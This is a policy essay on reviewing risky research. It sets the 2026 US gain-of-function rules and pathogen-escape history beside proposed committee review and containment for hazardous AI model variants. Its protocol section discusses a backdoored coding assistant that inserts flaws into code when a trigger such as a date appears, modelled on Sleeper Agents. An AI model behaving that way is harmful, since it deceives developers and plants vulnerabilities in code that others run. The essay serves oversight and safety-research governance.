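The White House policy of July 2026, which bars federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research, adds another layer of review for the most dangerous biology. The text that ASPR has published defines such research as work with a biological agent that satisfies two conditions. First, it must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

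- making the agent more harmful;
- disrupting immunity to it or making a vaccine less effective;
- making it resist treatment or evade detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

Second, the research must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". This condition does the most to limit which research qualifies, because some of the outcomes are common in ordinary biology. For example, researchers often adapt a human virus to infect mice, which changes its host range.

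The second condition is vaguer than the first. The policy's definition of such consequences is nearly circular: an event with a "substantially negative outcome" for something like public health or the economy. It gives examples, such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. ASPR calls the result "a single, clear standard". Scientists gave it mixed reviews, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), and even some who want tighter regulation fear that the wording will cause confusion. The 2024 policy it replaced had also left many biosafety officers unsure how to apply it.

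A reason to accept some vagueness is that a list can miss dangerous research that isn't on it. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy looks at the possible consequences of the research. This avoids the gaps in a list but leads to more arguments about individual cases.

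Review starts with the researcher, who must state in writing whether the work is, or might become, dangerous gain-of-function research. An official at the institution certifies the answer. If the work might qualify, an institutional review entity of at least five life-science experts without conflicts of interest must work with the researcher to weigh its risks and benefits. The policy encourages but does not require institutions to include local residents and biosafety committee members in the review entity.

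The project then goes to a single independent federal body, which should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable. The funding agency makes the decision. Research counts as a potential case only if experts would expect a dangerous outcome with "non-trivial likelihood".

The researcher must also submit a plan that shows how the experiment will avoid a dangerous result; a plan to contain one is not enough. If the work turns dangerous anyway, the researcher must stop immediately and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours. An institution can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years over a failure to notice and report such a result.

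Most researchers will presumably state that their work is harmless, and the federal body may audit up to 25% of these statements each year. Even at the full rate, assuming random selection, a false statement would have a 75% chance of escaping audit. Someone who made five false statements would have about a 76% chance of having at least one audited (1 − 0.75^5). That is a reasonable deterrent for an institution with many grants, provided that the auditors can recognise false statements.

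One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance (until 17 November 2026), and another gives them 180 days (until 16 January 2027). NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter deadline and says that paused projects can move forward once both the guidance and the federal review body exist.

The policy only encourages privately funded institutions to adopt equivalent procedures, but it warns that not doing so could affect their eligibility for federal funding and contracts. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that a government working group will explore further rules, including for private research.

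### The exemption for computational work

Purely computational research is exempt from review unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's lists of concern. The exemption covers developing models and software, and even using software to design new biological agents. Review begins when somebody proposes to make the agent in a laboratory.

Under the White House's new policy on high-risk life sciences research, a university could use a federal grant to fine-tune a biological model until it was very good at designing transmissible viruses, and nobody would be required to review the project. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the policy refers to the risks of AI but doesn't ban its use in hazardous projects. Instead, the White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments.

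The exemption makes sense if the danger starts in the laboratory, because a design on a computer can't infect anybody. It makes less sense for a model that many people could use to produce designs, since some of them might make the virus without federal funding. The policy leaves out the biology model, even though it is the closest to gain-of-function research of the four variants in the earlier worked example.

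### What a committee for models would review

Biologists now have one committee that considers how to do an experiment safely and another that considers whether it should be done at all. Most experiments on hazardous model variants need only the safety review. A small deceptive model made from public weights, for example, gives nobody a dangerous new ability, so a committee has little reason to debate whether it should exist. A model trained to be as good as possible at hazardous biology should get both reviews.

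The gain-of-function definition would have to be adapted carefully for AI. An equivalent rule might prohibit experiments that seek to make a model deceptive, which would have ruled out *Sleeper Agents*. The requirement to plan around the dangerous result would defeat the experiment, because the experiment depends on producing that result. The condition about serious consequences would still allow most work of this kind, so it matters more for AI than any list of bad behaviours.

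The committee should review the plan before training starts, while it is still easy to change. It should review the work again before staff connect the model to tools or to other people's systems, and before they share or publish the weights, because these changes are the most likely to invalidate the original assessment.

A committee can't foresee every danger before training. One reviewing the plan for the misaligned model in the earlier worked example would probably have expected its bad behaviour to stay narrow. An AI scheme therefore also needs something like the July policy's duty to stop and report when an experiment turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

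The draft NIH policy's levels of review translate fairly well. The right-hand column of this table is a suggestion.

| Who reviews | Example from the draft policy | Possible equivalent for models |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Natural Risk Group 1 organisms | Asking a published model ordinary test questions |
| One committee member | Natural Risk Group 2 organisms | Training a small public model to deceive, then reading its answers on an isolated machine |
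| The whole committee | Natural Risk Group 3 and 4 organisms | Letting a deceptive model write to systems that other people use |
| The committee and an outside authority | New pathogens with no recommended containment level | Training a capable model for hazardous biology |

A helpful-only version of an unreleased frontier model belongs in one of the two lower rows because of the risk of theft. The committee could approve a standard set of tests and storage rules once, and developers could apply them to each new model without another meeting.

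Three years is too long for an approval to last in AI. One year seems better, with an earlier review if the researchers switch to a more capable base model or somebody publishes a much better way to draw out a model's abilities.

### One protocol: a coding model with a backdoor

Suppose a university group wants to train the small backdoored model from the earlier worked example and run it as a coding assistant, to see whether human reviewers notice the flaws it inserts. What would a committee ask?

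A review committee would start with the parent model, as a biosafety committee starts with the parent of a modified organism. Because the parent in this case is a weak public model, ordinary storage is enough.

The modification needs more attention, particularly the choice of trigger. *Sleeper Agents* used the year 2024 as its trigger. Once such a year arrives, any forgotten copy of the model with access to the date would insert flaws into the code it writes for users. A long random string would almost never appear by accident, so the committee could require one unless the study depends on a realistic trigger. If that trigger is a date, the committee could require the group to delete the model before then.

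The committee would also ask how the group will know that the model behaves normally without its trigger. A few hundred clean results would not rule out a rare flaw or show whether other phrases might also set the model off.

Most of the risk comes from the procedure. The group wants to connect the model to a code repository, so the committee should ask who else takes code from it and whether anybody plans to train another model on that code. If another research project takes code from the repository, the group should use a separate copy, block automatic publication of the code and delete the copy afterwards.

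The committee should also ask whether everyone who will run the assistant knows it has a backdoor. The human reviewers can't know in advance without spoiling the experiment, but somebody must tell them afterwards, before they reuse any of the code. The file needs a named owner who will still be at the university when the experiment ends.

Finally, the committee considers what the group will publish. A paper with examples of flawed code adds little risk. Publishing the weights is riskier, so the group could share them only on request, with a clear label, and return to the committee before posting them publicly.

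Under the suggested levels, one member could immediately approve the training and the tests on an isolated machine. The full committee would consider the repository. A careful group would already have thought of most of these precautions but might well have missed the problem with the date.

It is harder to say what an unaffiliated member would add. A neighbourhood resident has an obvious interest in a virus laboratory but little in this experiment, because the people at risk are those who might end up running the flawed code. A maintainer of widely used free software would represent them better.

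### Review bodies at AI developers

Developers already have internal safety bodies, but these mostly deal with models the company intends to use or sell. In 2024, OpenAI gave a board committee the authority to delay a model's release over safety concerns. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer and a review before internal deployment. A deceptive model that stays on a research cluster may never be considered for release or internal deployment.

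Staff at these companies also have a larger conflict of interest than university scientists, because many own shares or options. A strict rule against financial interests could exclude almost every employee from voting on work that affects a product. A company committee would therefore need its outside members more than a university committee does, and would probably also need a rule like William & Mary's.

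In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. An evaluator who works alongside the researchers could hear about an experiment before it starts, which is better than reading about it in a report. But evaluators can only object to an experiment unless the developer also gives them a veto.

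The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 relies on other tools. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Illinois has gone further by passing an audit law. Audits can show whether a company follows its own procedures, but an auditor does not normally approve each experiment in advance. If the company has no procedure for hazardous variants, the auditor may have nothing to check.

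The legislation that Amodei proposed in November 2026 comes closer to prior approval, but it wouldn't suit small variants well, because they pose local risks that a regulator doesn't need to know about.

Stanford University has tried something more like a biosafety committee for AI research. Bernstein, Levi, Magnus and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review*, describe a panel that researchers had to satisfy before they could receive funding from a university AI grant programme. The panel considered 41 proposals in its first year, and possible misuse was among its most common concerns. Of the researchers surveyed, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

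These figures are encouraging, but they reflect the researchers' own impressions and do not show that the panel prevented any harm. The panel also dealt more with effects on society than with containment. Its experience does show that AI researchers will tolerate a review before they start work, at least when a grant depends on it.

### Whether review would slow safety research

Researchers who study deceptive models have good reason to dislike needing a committee's approval before they start. They often train many versions in quick succession, choosing each one after seeing how the last behaved. A committee that met once a month would delay each new plan by about two weeks on average, even if it approved every plan at the first meeting. A 90-day federal review like the one for gain-of-function research would delay them much longer.

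Committee review could also burden the wrong people. A safety team would need permission to put a backdoor in a tiny model, while a product team could train a far more capable model without asking the committee. Some safety researchers would then choose other subjects, much as some biologists avoid select agents. That would be a loss, because developers learn from experiments like *Sleeper Agents* that their safety training doesn't work.

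The committee could exempt low-risk work or let one person approve it. Biology is moving towards this with delegated review, and a colleague who knows the field could probably clear a simple protocol the same day. The committee could also approve a range of experiments at once, such as training any backdoor into any public model below a certain size on an isolated machine. The team could then train 50 versions without asking again. Exemptions should depend on what the model can do and what it connects to, whatever the team's purpose, to avoid penalising safety research. A product team that removed the refusals from a frontier model would need the same approval as a safety team doing the same thing.

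However, the person who decides that an experiment is low-risk will usually be the person who wants to run it. CDC's figures on restricted experiments don't help much here, because they cover only the researchers who asked. A committee could adopt the July policy's remedy and audit a random sample of the experiments that researchers had declared exempt. With 200 such experiments a year, a 5% sample would mean ten short conversations.

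On balance, requiring one colleague's approval is justified for work on small public models, because it takes little effort and could prevent an embarrassing accident. The committee for the most dangerous variants is meant to delay work somewhat, and there should be few enough of these variants for it to meet at short notice.

Small research groups may not have five suitable people to form a committee. The draft NIH policy allows an outside organisation to run a biosafety committee on an institution's behalf, and several AI groups could share a committee run this way. The organisers would have to make sure that its income did not depend on its clients' goodwill, since a committee that lost business by rejecting projects would be under pressure to approve them.

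## The record of pathogen escapes and the reliability of containment

When a committee approves an experiment, it relies on the containment to work. But pathogens have escaped from university, government and military laboratories, including one with BSL-4 facilities. Investigators have usually worked out why.

### Birmingham and Sverdlovsk

Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, was the last person known to have died of smallpox. She caught it in 1978, less than a year after the last natural case. A laboratory one floor below her workplace held the virus, but she apparently never went in. The escape was discovered only because she fell ill. Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, write that how the virus reached her is still conjecture, so nobody knows for certain which barrier failed. Her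 death strengthened the case for moving the world's remaining smallpox samples to two repositories.

In April 1979, workers at a Soviet military anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged exhaust filter, and nobody replaced it before the machines started again. The machines ran for several hours and blew spores over a ceramics factory and the nearby town. Most of the people who fell ill lived or worked within 4 kilometres, but animals caught anthrax up to 60 kilometres away. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths. Witnesses put the deaths at about 105, and the true figure is unknown because the KGB destroyed most of the hospital records.

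Officials blamed contaminated meat, although autopsies showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. The government did not admit the accident for 13 years. Workers had warned the plant before the accident about clogged filters and neglected maintenance checks.

### SARS in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing

The SARS epidemic ended in July 2003. Within a year, laboratories in three Asian cities had caused new infections.

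The first was in Singapore in August. A graduate student caught SARS in a BSL-3 laboratory while working with West Nile virus samples, not knowing that they also contained SARS virus. Investigators found that the laboratory had poor records and defective equipment, and that the student had too little training for BSL-3 work. The student had contact with 84 people while ill, but none of them caught the disease.

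In December, a military researcher in a BSL-4 laboratory in Taipei found a leaking waste bag. He was in a hurry to travel, so he cleaned up without proper disinfection or protective equipment, then flew to a conference in Singapore. The virus again did not spread, although WHO counted 74 contacts. WHO's investigators learned that staff worked 12- to 14-hour shifts and that the laboratory had no procedure for reporting incidents. Airlocks and air-supplied suits give little protection when a tired worker handles a spill outside the normal procedure.

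The Beijing escape was the worst of the three. In February 2004, a student at the National Institute of Virology apparently failed to kill the virus in a sample before taking it to the electron microscopy room. The student and another who used the room fell ill. In March, a third student caught SARS, although she did not work with the virus or in the BSL-3 laboratory. She travelled home by train while ill and infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people. A postdoctoral researcher at the institute caught SARS separately in April.

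The total was 11 cases and one death. The authorities discovered the outbreak through the nurse in April and stopped it by quarantining 747 people. Blood tests in May confirmed the two infections from February. Both students had been in hospital at the time, so a prompt diagnosis might have led the institute to the faulty inactivation method before anyone outside fell ill.

### Pirbright and Lanzhou

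A public research institute and the vaccine company Merial shared the Pirbright site in southern England. In August 2007, cattle on a nearby farm developed foot-and-mouth disease. The strain dated from 1967 and no longer circulated anywhere, which pointed to Pirbright, the only British site allowed to hold the virus.

Merial treated its waste with citric acid, which people at the site knew was not enough by itself. The waste then flowed through underground pipes to the institute's treatment plant for final disinfection. The pipes were old and damaged, and investigators concluded that they had very probably leaked. Floodwater and construction vehicles carried contaminated mud off the site. People at Pirbright had known about the damage for some time, but nobody had repaired it.

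In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright site in Surrey, which the Institute for Animal Health shared with the vaccine maker Merial. The virus infected animals at eight premises. The outbreak led to the slaughter of 1,578 animals and cost about £200 million. Officials declared it over too early and relaxed their checks, and a second group of farms reported infections in September. The institute and Merial blamed each other. Merial had been growing the strain in quantities of up to 10,000 litres while the institute used tiny amounts, but investigators never established which organisation the virus came from.

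The largest escape by number of people infected came from a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China. In July and August 2019, the factory used expired disinfectant, so its waste gas still contained live *Brucella* bacteria. The wind carried them to a veterinary research institute and to homes nearby. The first infections were detected at the institute in November. By the end of November 2020, the city had tested 68,571 people and found 10,528 infections, about 15%. The authorities revoked the factory's licence and reported no deaths.

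The bacterium that escaped at Lanzhou was a weakened vaccine strain. At both Pirbright and Lanzhou, the amount of material probably mattered as much as the danger of the organism, which supports the biosafety manual's practice of raising the containment level for large cultures.

### Live anthrax from American laboratories

In June 2014, staff at a CDC laboratory in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with a chemical that was supposed to kill them. They checked for growth after 24 hours, saw none, and sent the samples to laboratories with lower containment. About a week later, a colleague noticed that bacteria had grown on a plate still in the incubator. Dozens of staff might have inhaled spores, but nobody fell ill. CDC temporarily stopped sending material out of its high-containment laboratories.

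A year later, a company in Maryland found live anthrax spores in a sample that was supposed to contain only dead ones. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah that used radiation to kill spores before supplying them to other laboratories. Dugway had sent live spores to dozens of laboratories over about a decade. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) records no infections from either incident.

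These incidents matter even though nobody was harmed. Dugway is probably the most worrying case for someone who looks after model weights, because the organisation believed for years that what it was sending out was harmless, its own tests seemed to confirm this, and it learned otherwise from a recipient.

### What the counts include

It is unclear whether two of the most important possible escapes should be counted. The H1N1 influenza that spread worldwide in 1977 closely resembled strains from around 1950. Manheim and Lewis consider it nearly certain that people reintroduced it, but nobody knows whether this happened through a laboratory accident, a vaccine trial or a deliberate release. The origin of COVID-19 is also unresolved. WHO's advisers find spread from animals the best-supported explanation but cannot exclude a laboratory accident, because they have not received all the information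 they requested.

For 2000 to 2021, Blacksell and colleagues found published reports of 16 pathogen escapes and 309 laboratory-acquired infections, eight of them fatal. Half of the infections were with one kind of salmonella, and 109 of those came from a single American outbreak linked mostly to teaching and clinical laboratories. The total is therefore weak evidence about high-containment research.

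The 16 escapes are just as varied. Four stayed inside the laboratory, and one of those was the 2014 discovery of forgotten smallpox vials, which released nothing. Only five of the 16 entries list human infections, and one of these, Lanzhou, accounts for more than 99% of the people infected.

*Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), a later review with some of the same authors, covered 2000 to 2024 and found 712 infections. That is more than double the earlier review's total, although the later one covered only three more years. The second search probably found reports that the first had missed or excluded, and a third would probably find more.

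Manheim and Lewis listed 71 events between 1975 and 2016 involving especially dangerous pathogens. They included deliberate releases as well as accidents, and drew on news stories and documents obtained under freedom-of-information laws. Their table is rough in places. For example, it classes smallpox as a bacterium. But it is a useful check on the medical literature, because an earlier review of published papers had found only three of the 71 events.

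### Under-reporting and missing denominators

Laboratory staff have good reasons to keep quiet about an accident. They may be blamed even if they took every precaution, and their laboratory may lose its funding. Governments also worry about their reputations. Some infections go unreported because nobody realises they began in the laboratory. A technician who catches tuberculosis or COVID-19 in a city where it is common will probably assume the infection came from elsewhere.

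The best evidence on the size of the problem comes from an anonymous survey in Belgium, which Manheim and Lewis describe. The public record contained three laboratory-acquired infections, none with a risk class 3 pathogen. The survey, which covered 2007 to 2012, found another 74 to 95, including 19 to 26 with class 3 pathogens such as those that cause tuberculosis and rabies. On these figures, the public record included only 3% or 4% of infections.

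Mandatory reporting gives a more complete record of incidents. In *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) counted 928 reports to Canada's national system from 2016 to 2022, including 361 confirmed exposures. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of thefts in 2024.

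The American figure of 273 releases is less alarming than it sounds because it includes any occupational exposure and any escape of an agent from the primary barrier, such as a spill outside a cabinet in a sealed BSL-3 room. None of the releases caused an illness. Losses of samples are often harmless too. The Federal Select Agent Program (2022) attributed four of the 13 losses that laboratories reported in 2020 to accounting errors and the other nine to staff destroying samples by mistake.

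Turning such counts into a rate requires dividing them by the amount of work done, which is usually unknown. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) reports that the United States had 1,362 BSL-3 laboratories in 2008 but that no official worldwide figure existed. Even for select agents, dividing the 273 releases by the 230 registered entities would not give a valid rate, because unregistered laboratories also report releases. They submitted 89 of the 158 reports in 2020.

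Trends are also hard to interpret. Reports of releases rose by 73% between 2020 and 2024, which could mean more accidents, more lab work or more honest reporting by staff. Manheim and Lewis thought that an earlier rise came from better reporting and that the true number of accidents had stayed level or fallen.

### Why exposures outnumber escapes

From 2004 to 2010, according to Merler and colleagues, American laboratories notified CDC of 639 releases of select agents. Eleven led to infections, and none of the eleven workers died or infected anyone else. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023* shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, with confirmed exposures involving 67 pathogens and toxins but only three confirmed infections.

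An exposure leads to an escape only if the worker receives a large enough dose, vaccination or prompt antibiotics fail to prevent infection, and the pathogen can spread to others. Anthrax and *Brucella* hardly ever pass from person to person, and a worker who knows about the accident can stay at home. This is why GovAI can describe laboratory accidents as frequent but usually of lower consequence.

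The Federal Select Agent Program says that since 2003 no laboratory worker has died because of work with select agents in regulated laboratories, and that no cases in the general public have been reported. In 2009, Malcolm Casadaban, a researcher at the University of Chicago, died of plague, and how he caught it is still unclear. He worked with a weakened strain that the select-agent rules exclude, so his death does not contradict the statement. But a safety record that covers only regulated strains makes the work as a whole look safer than it is.

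### How a small yearly risk adds up

Suppose the probability that one laboratory has an escape in one year is *p*. The probability that it has none is 1 − *p*. If *N* laboratories work for *T* years, and their accidents are independent, the probability that none of them ever has an escape is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* × *T* times. The probability of at least one escape is therefore:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N* × *T*)

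If a laboratory's annual probability of an escape, *p*, is 0.2%, it would go 500 years between escapes on average. Fifty such laboratories accumulate 500 laboratory-years in a decade, so the probability of at least one escape among them, *P*, is 1 − 0.998^500, or about 63%. To keep *P* below 1%, *p* would have to be about 0.002%, or one escape in 50,000 laboratory-years.

The result depends on *p*, and researchers disagree about its value. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby argued in 2014 for a figure of at least 0.2%, based on four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years at American BSL-3 laboratories. Two years earlier, Lynn Klotz and Edward Sylvester had used 0.3% for an escape from a laboratory working on potential pandemic pathogens.

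The American program's record gives another estimate. If about 230 entities were registered in each of the 22 years from 2003 to 2024, they worked a combined 5,060 years or so without a reported case among the public. When an event has not happened in *n* trials, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below roughly 3/*n*, which here is 0.06% per entity per year.

| Basis of the estimate | What it measures | *p* per year | Chance of at least one in 500 laboratory-years |
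|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | Infection of a worker | 0.2% | 63% |
| Klotz and Sylvester | Escape | 0.3% | 78% |
| No reported public cases, 2003 to 2024 | Upper limit for escape | 0.06% | 26% |

These figures disagree less than they seem to, because an infected worker may not infect anyone else. Manheim and Lewis cite Klotz's later guess that a flu virus released into the community might start a pandemic 15% of the time. If every infected worker released the virus into the community, the 0.2% figure would imply a 0.03% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year, or about 14% over 500 laboratory-years.

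The most prominent critic was Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory in Rotterdam had made a bird flu virus transmissible between ferrets. He objected that an average for all American BSL-3 laboratories did not apply to his own, which had stricter equipment and vaccinated its staff, and he estimated a far lower risk. He was right that laboratories differ, but his method multiplied together the reductions from several safeguards, which is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. They can fail together, as they did in Taipei when one man in a hurry skipped both the disinfection and the protective equipment.

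My table's last row has weaknesses in the other direction.

The estimate covers only reported cases, and many registered laboratories hold agents that rarely pass between people. It also depends on the definition of an escape. Blacksell and colleagues list a January 2015 incident in which two primates were infected at a Tulane University research centre. Counting that as an escape would raise the upper limit to about 0.09%, and counting Dugway's shipments would raise it further.

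Uncertainty about *p* also changes the answer. Suppose it is equally likely that *p* is 0.02% or 0.38% at every laboratory. The average is still 0.2%, but the chance of an escape in 500 laboratory-years is either 9.5% or 85%, which averages to 47% instead of 63%. Any single percentage from this formula is therefore somewhat suspect. The formula is more useful for showing how quickly the risk grows with the number of laboratories.

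### What caused the accidents

Blacksell and colleagues attribute 69% of the infections and ten of the 16 escapes to procedural errors. That category is broad enough to include both a researcher sniffing a bacterial culture and the Lanzhou factory's use of expired disinfectant, which was arguably a failure of management. If investigators stop at "human error", they may retrain one person without removing the expired disinfectant.

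In a larger study, *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025*, Dhawan, Lim and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,126 incidents, 148 of which led to outbreaks of at least five cases. They found that the danger of the pathogen largely determined whether people died, while outbreaks depended more on how the laboratory operated. A tier based only on the organism would therefore be a poor guide to the chance of an outbreak.

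Failed inactivation was the strongest predictor of an outbreak, with an odds ratio of 99.8, according to CIDRAP's *Century-long analysis of biosafety incidents identifies strongest predictors of outbreaks, deaths*. The ratio was 5.9 for leaks of wastewater or aerosols and 4.4 for poor decontamination or waste handling. An odds ratio compares the odds of an outbreak after one cause with the odds after a reference cause. If 1% of incidents with the reference cause led to outbreaks, a ratio of 99.8 would mean that about 50% of incidents with failed inactivation did.

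That number is probably too high, because when inactivation fails and nobody falls ill, as at Dugway, the laboratory may never find out, so the harmless failures are missing from the data. But the direction of the result makes sense, because people drop their other precautions once they believe a pathogen is dead. In 1955, Cutter Laboratories, a Californian company, sold polio vaccine that still contained live virus, which severely paralysed 164 people and killed ten.

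Mix-ups between dangerous and harmless strains cause similar trouble. In 2004, workers at Boston University caught tularemia from what they believed was a harmless variant of the bacterium. Around the same time, a private company sent thousands of laboratories around the world test kits that contained the influenza strain behind the 1957 pandemic instead of a harmless one. Nobody was infected, but most people under 50 would have had no immunity.

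### Which causes apply to model weights

Needlesticks, splashes and animal bites have no counterpart in handling files. Most of the causes behind the larger escapes do:

| Cause | Cases | Counterpart for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Failed inactivation | Beijing, CDC, Dugway | Staff share a model after training that only appeared to remove a dangerous behaviour |
| Neglected maintenance | Sverdlovsk, Pirbright, Lanzhou | An engineer switches off an outbound limit for an upgrade and nobody restores it |
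| Mix-up | Singapore, Boston, the influenza kits | Somebody deploys or sends the wrong checkpoint |
| Confusion between organisations | Pirbright | A developer and its cloud provider each expect the other to check access rights |
| Haste | Taipei | A researcher copies a file to a laptop before a flight |

Failed inactivation is the most serious of these. The CDC plate revealed the mistake within about a week, but no equivalent check exists for a backdoored model.

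Maintenance failures should be easier to prevent with AI models than in biology. Inspecting Pirbright's underground pipes required digging or sending in a camera, whereas software can check every hour that a limit on outbound data is working. But someone still has to read the alert and act on it, and people at both Sverdlovsk and Pirbright knew about the faults before the escapes.

Confusion over which organisation is responsible may be worse for AI than it was at Pirbright, where two organisations shared one set of drains. A hazardous variant may pass through a developer, a cloud company and an outside evaluator, and each may keep a copy. The simplest remedy is a written agreement that names one person responsible for each connection between them and specifies who pays for repairs.

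The accident figures barely cover theft, though it does happen. Investigators concluded that the anthrax in the 2001 letters came from a researcher's own laboratory. Theft may well be the main risk for model weights, so a developer cannot take a value of *p* from biology's accident rates.

### Why an outbreak can end and a leak may not

An outbreak from an escaped pathogen dies out if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. It can also die out by chance when the average is higher, because the first few patients may infect nobody. In a simple model where the number of people each case infects follows a Poisson distribution with mean *R*, the probability *q* that an outbreak from one case dies out satisfies *q* = *e*^(*R*(*q* − 1)). This probability is about 42% when *R* is 1.5 and 20% when *R* is 2.

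Health authorities can improve these odds with quarantine, which reduces *R*. Patients also stop infecting people when they eventually recover or die. The infected laboratory workers in Singapore and Taipei did not pass the virus on, and the Beijing outbreak ended after three generations of infection.

Unlike a pathogen, a leaked model file can spread without hosts, and its developer can't recall the copies. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum.

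Some leaks will cause no harm. A thief may keep the file secret or lose interest, and a frontier model is of little use to someone without expensive chips. But a developer can't count on any of this when deciding how to store a file, and it has nothing like quarantine to contain a leak afterward.

In the American figures, only 11 of 639 reported releases led to an infection, or one in 58. If every release of a file put a usable copy in someone else's hands, a developer could have only 1/58 as many releases as those laboratories for the same number of serious events. This is only a rough illustration, because many laboratory releases resemble an employee opening the wrong file inside the company, which does no lasting harm. But the part of the laboratories' safety record that depends on doses, immunity and quarantine does not carry over to model weights.

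Developers can reduce the risk of a leak by keeping hazardous variants in fewer places and for less time, as well as by making each place more secure. Suppose a company keeps 20 variants for three years, and people can open each one from five places. That makes 300 place-years. If each place had a 0.2% chance of a leak per year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 45%. Keeping each variant in only one place would reduce this to about 11%, and also deleting them all after one year would reduce it to about 4%. To get the same 4% with five places and three years, the company would have to divide the annual chance of a leak at each place by 15.

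The calculation leaves out theft, and a thief might get into several places with one stolen password. It also gives all 20 variants equal weight, although a permanent leak would matter far more for a helpful-only frontier model than for a small backdoored one.

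## Reporting containment failures in laboratories and at AI developers

A laboratory that loses or releases a select agent must tell the federal government immediately, even if nobody is harmed. AI developers have fewer such duties. The public first learned of the best-documented AI containment failure of 2026 from the company the models had attacked.

### Thefts, losses and releases

Laboratories must report the theft, loss or release of a select agent as soon as they discover it, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS/CDC Form 3*. A theft is an unlawful taking, and a loss is a failure to account for an agent. A release includes any exposure of a worker and any escape past the primary barriers. The duty also applies to unregistered laboratories, such as a hospital laboratory that finds plague bacteria in a patient's sample.

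The first notice can be a telephone call or an email to CDC or APHIS. For a theft or loss, the laboratory must give the building and room and estimate how much is missing and when it disappeared. It must list the law enforcement agencies it has told or intends to tell, according to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal rules. The laboratory must report a loss even if it finds the material the next morning. The complete form is due within seven calendar days of discovery.

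Splitting the report in two is sensible because the authorities can act on the first notice while the laboratory is still working out what went wrong. eCFR's *Incident response* also requires registered laboratories to have plans that cover theft, loss, release and inventory discrepancies, and to keep those plans in the workplace where staff can read them.

### What the program publishes

Two laws from 2002 require the health and agriculture secretaries to tell Congress each year how many notifications they received and what kind. The activist group Judicial Watch obtained the report for 2020, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Notifications of Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2021), through a freedom-of-information request. The program also publishes annual reports for the public, the first of which covered 2015.

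In the latest edition, for 2024, the program describes the nine losses and 273 releases mentioned earlier. One laboratory recovered its missing agent, and the other eight losses were record-keeping problems. Of the releases, 42 carried little or no risk of exposure. The other 231 exposed workers. Laboratories gave 945 people medical checks or treatment, and none fell ill.

Unregistered laboratories accounted for 876 of those 945 people, probably because staff at a diagnostic laboratory often handle a sample on an open bench before anyone knows what is in it. An AI developer with a new, untested checkpoint is in much the same position.

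The program passed 14 security matters to the FBI, including the nine losses, two discoveries of agents outside registered space or missing from the inventory, a trespasser who never entered registered space, and a suspected phishing email. The last two are near misses, which are useful to count because they show what people are attempting. Two government inspectors general also run confidential reporting systems, but these received one report in 2024 and no more than five in any year since 2015. That is very few for nearly 9,000 people approved for access, so either there is little to report or staff do not use the systems.

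The annual report's main limitation is that it consists almost entirely of totals. Readers can learn that 83 releases came from registered laboratories, but not which laboratories or how each one responded.

### The draft NIH policy on incidents

NIH's draft biosafety policy would make individual reports public. Institutions must currently report significant problems within 30 days and certain exposures immediately, but outsiders can obtain the reports only through a freedom-of-information request.

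Under the draft, an institution would notify NIH within 24 hours and send a full report within 30 days. The duty would apply to:

- a confirmed or possible laboratory-acquired infection;
- any release that could put the community at risk;
- any incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, including an equipment failure that a backup system dealt with;
- an exposure at BSL-2 that needs treatment specific to the agent;
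- any violation of the rules, such as working without the committee's approval.

Lower-risk incidents, such as a bite from a laboratory animal at BSL-2 that needs only first aid, would go to the institution's own biosafety committee. Minor spills that staff cleaned up properly would generally need no report. The institution would have to post all incident reports on its website, including those not sent to NIH, and keep them there for at least five years. NIH's final response would appear alongside them. NIH would also publish an annual summary to show trends.

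The draft would set up a National Biosafety Data and Safety Analysis Center, a research body that the government funds but does not run directly. Institutions could use this separate channel to send confidential reports of near misses, failures of secondary safeguards and procedural problems. The center would remove identifying details and analyse the reports. NIH promises not to use these reports for enforcement or funding decisions, provided the incident caused no infection or release into the environment.

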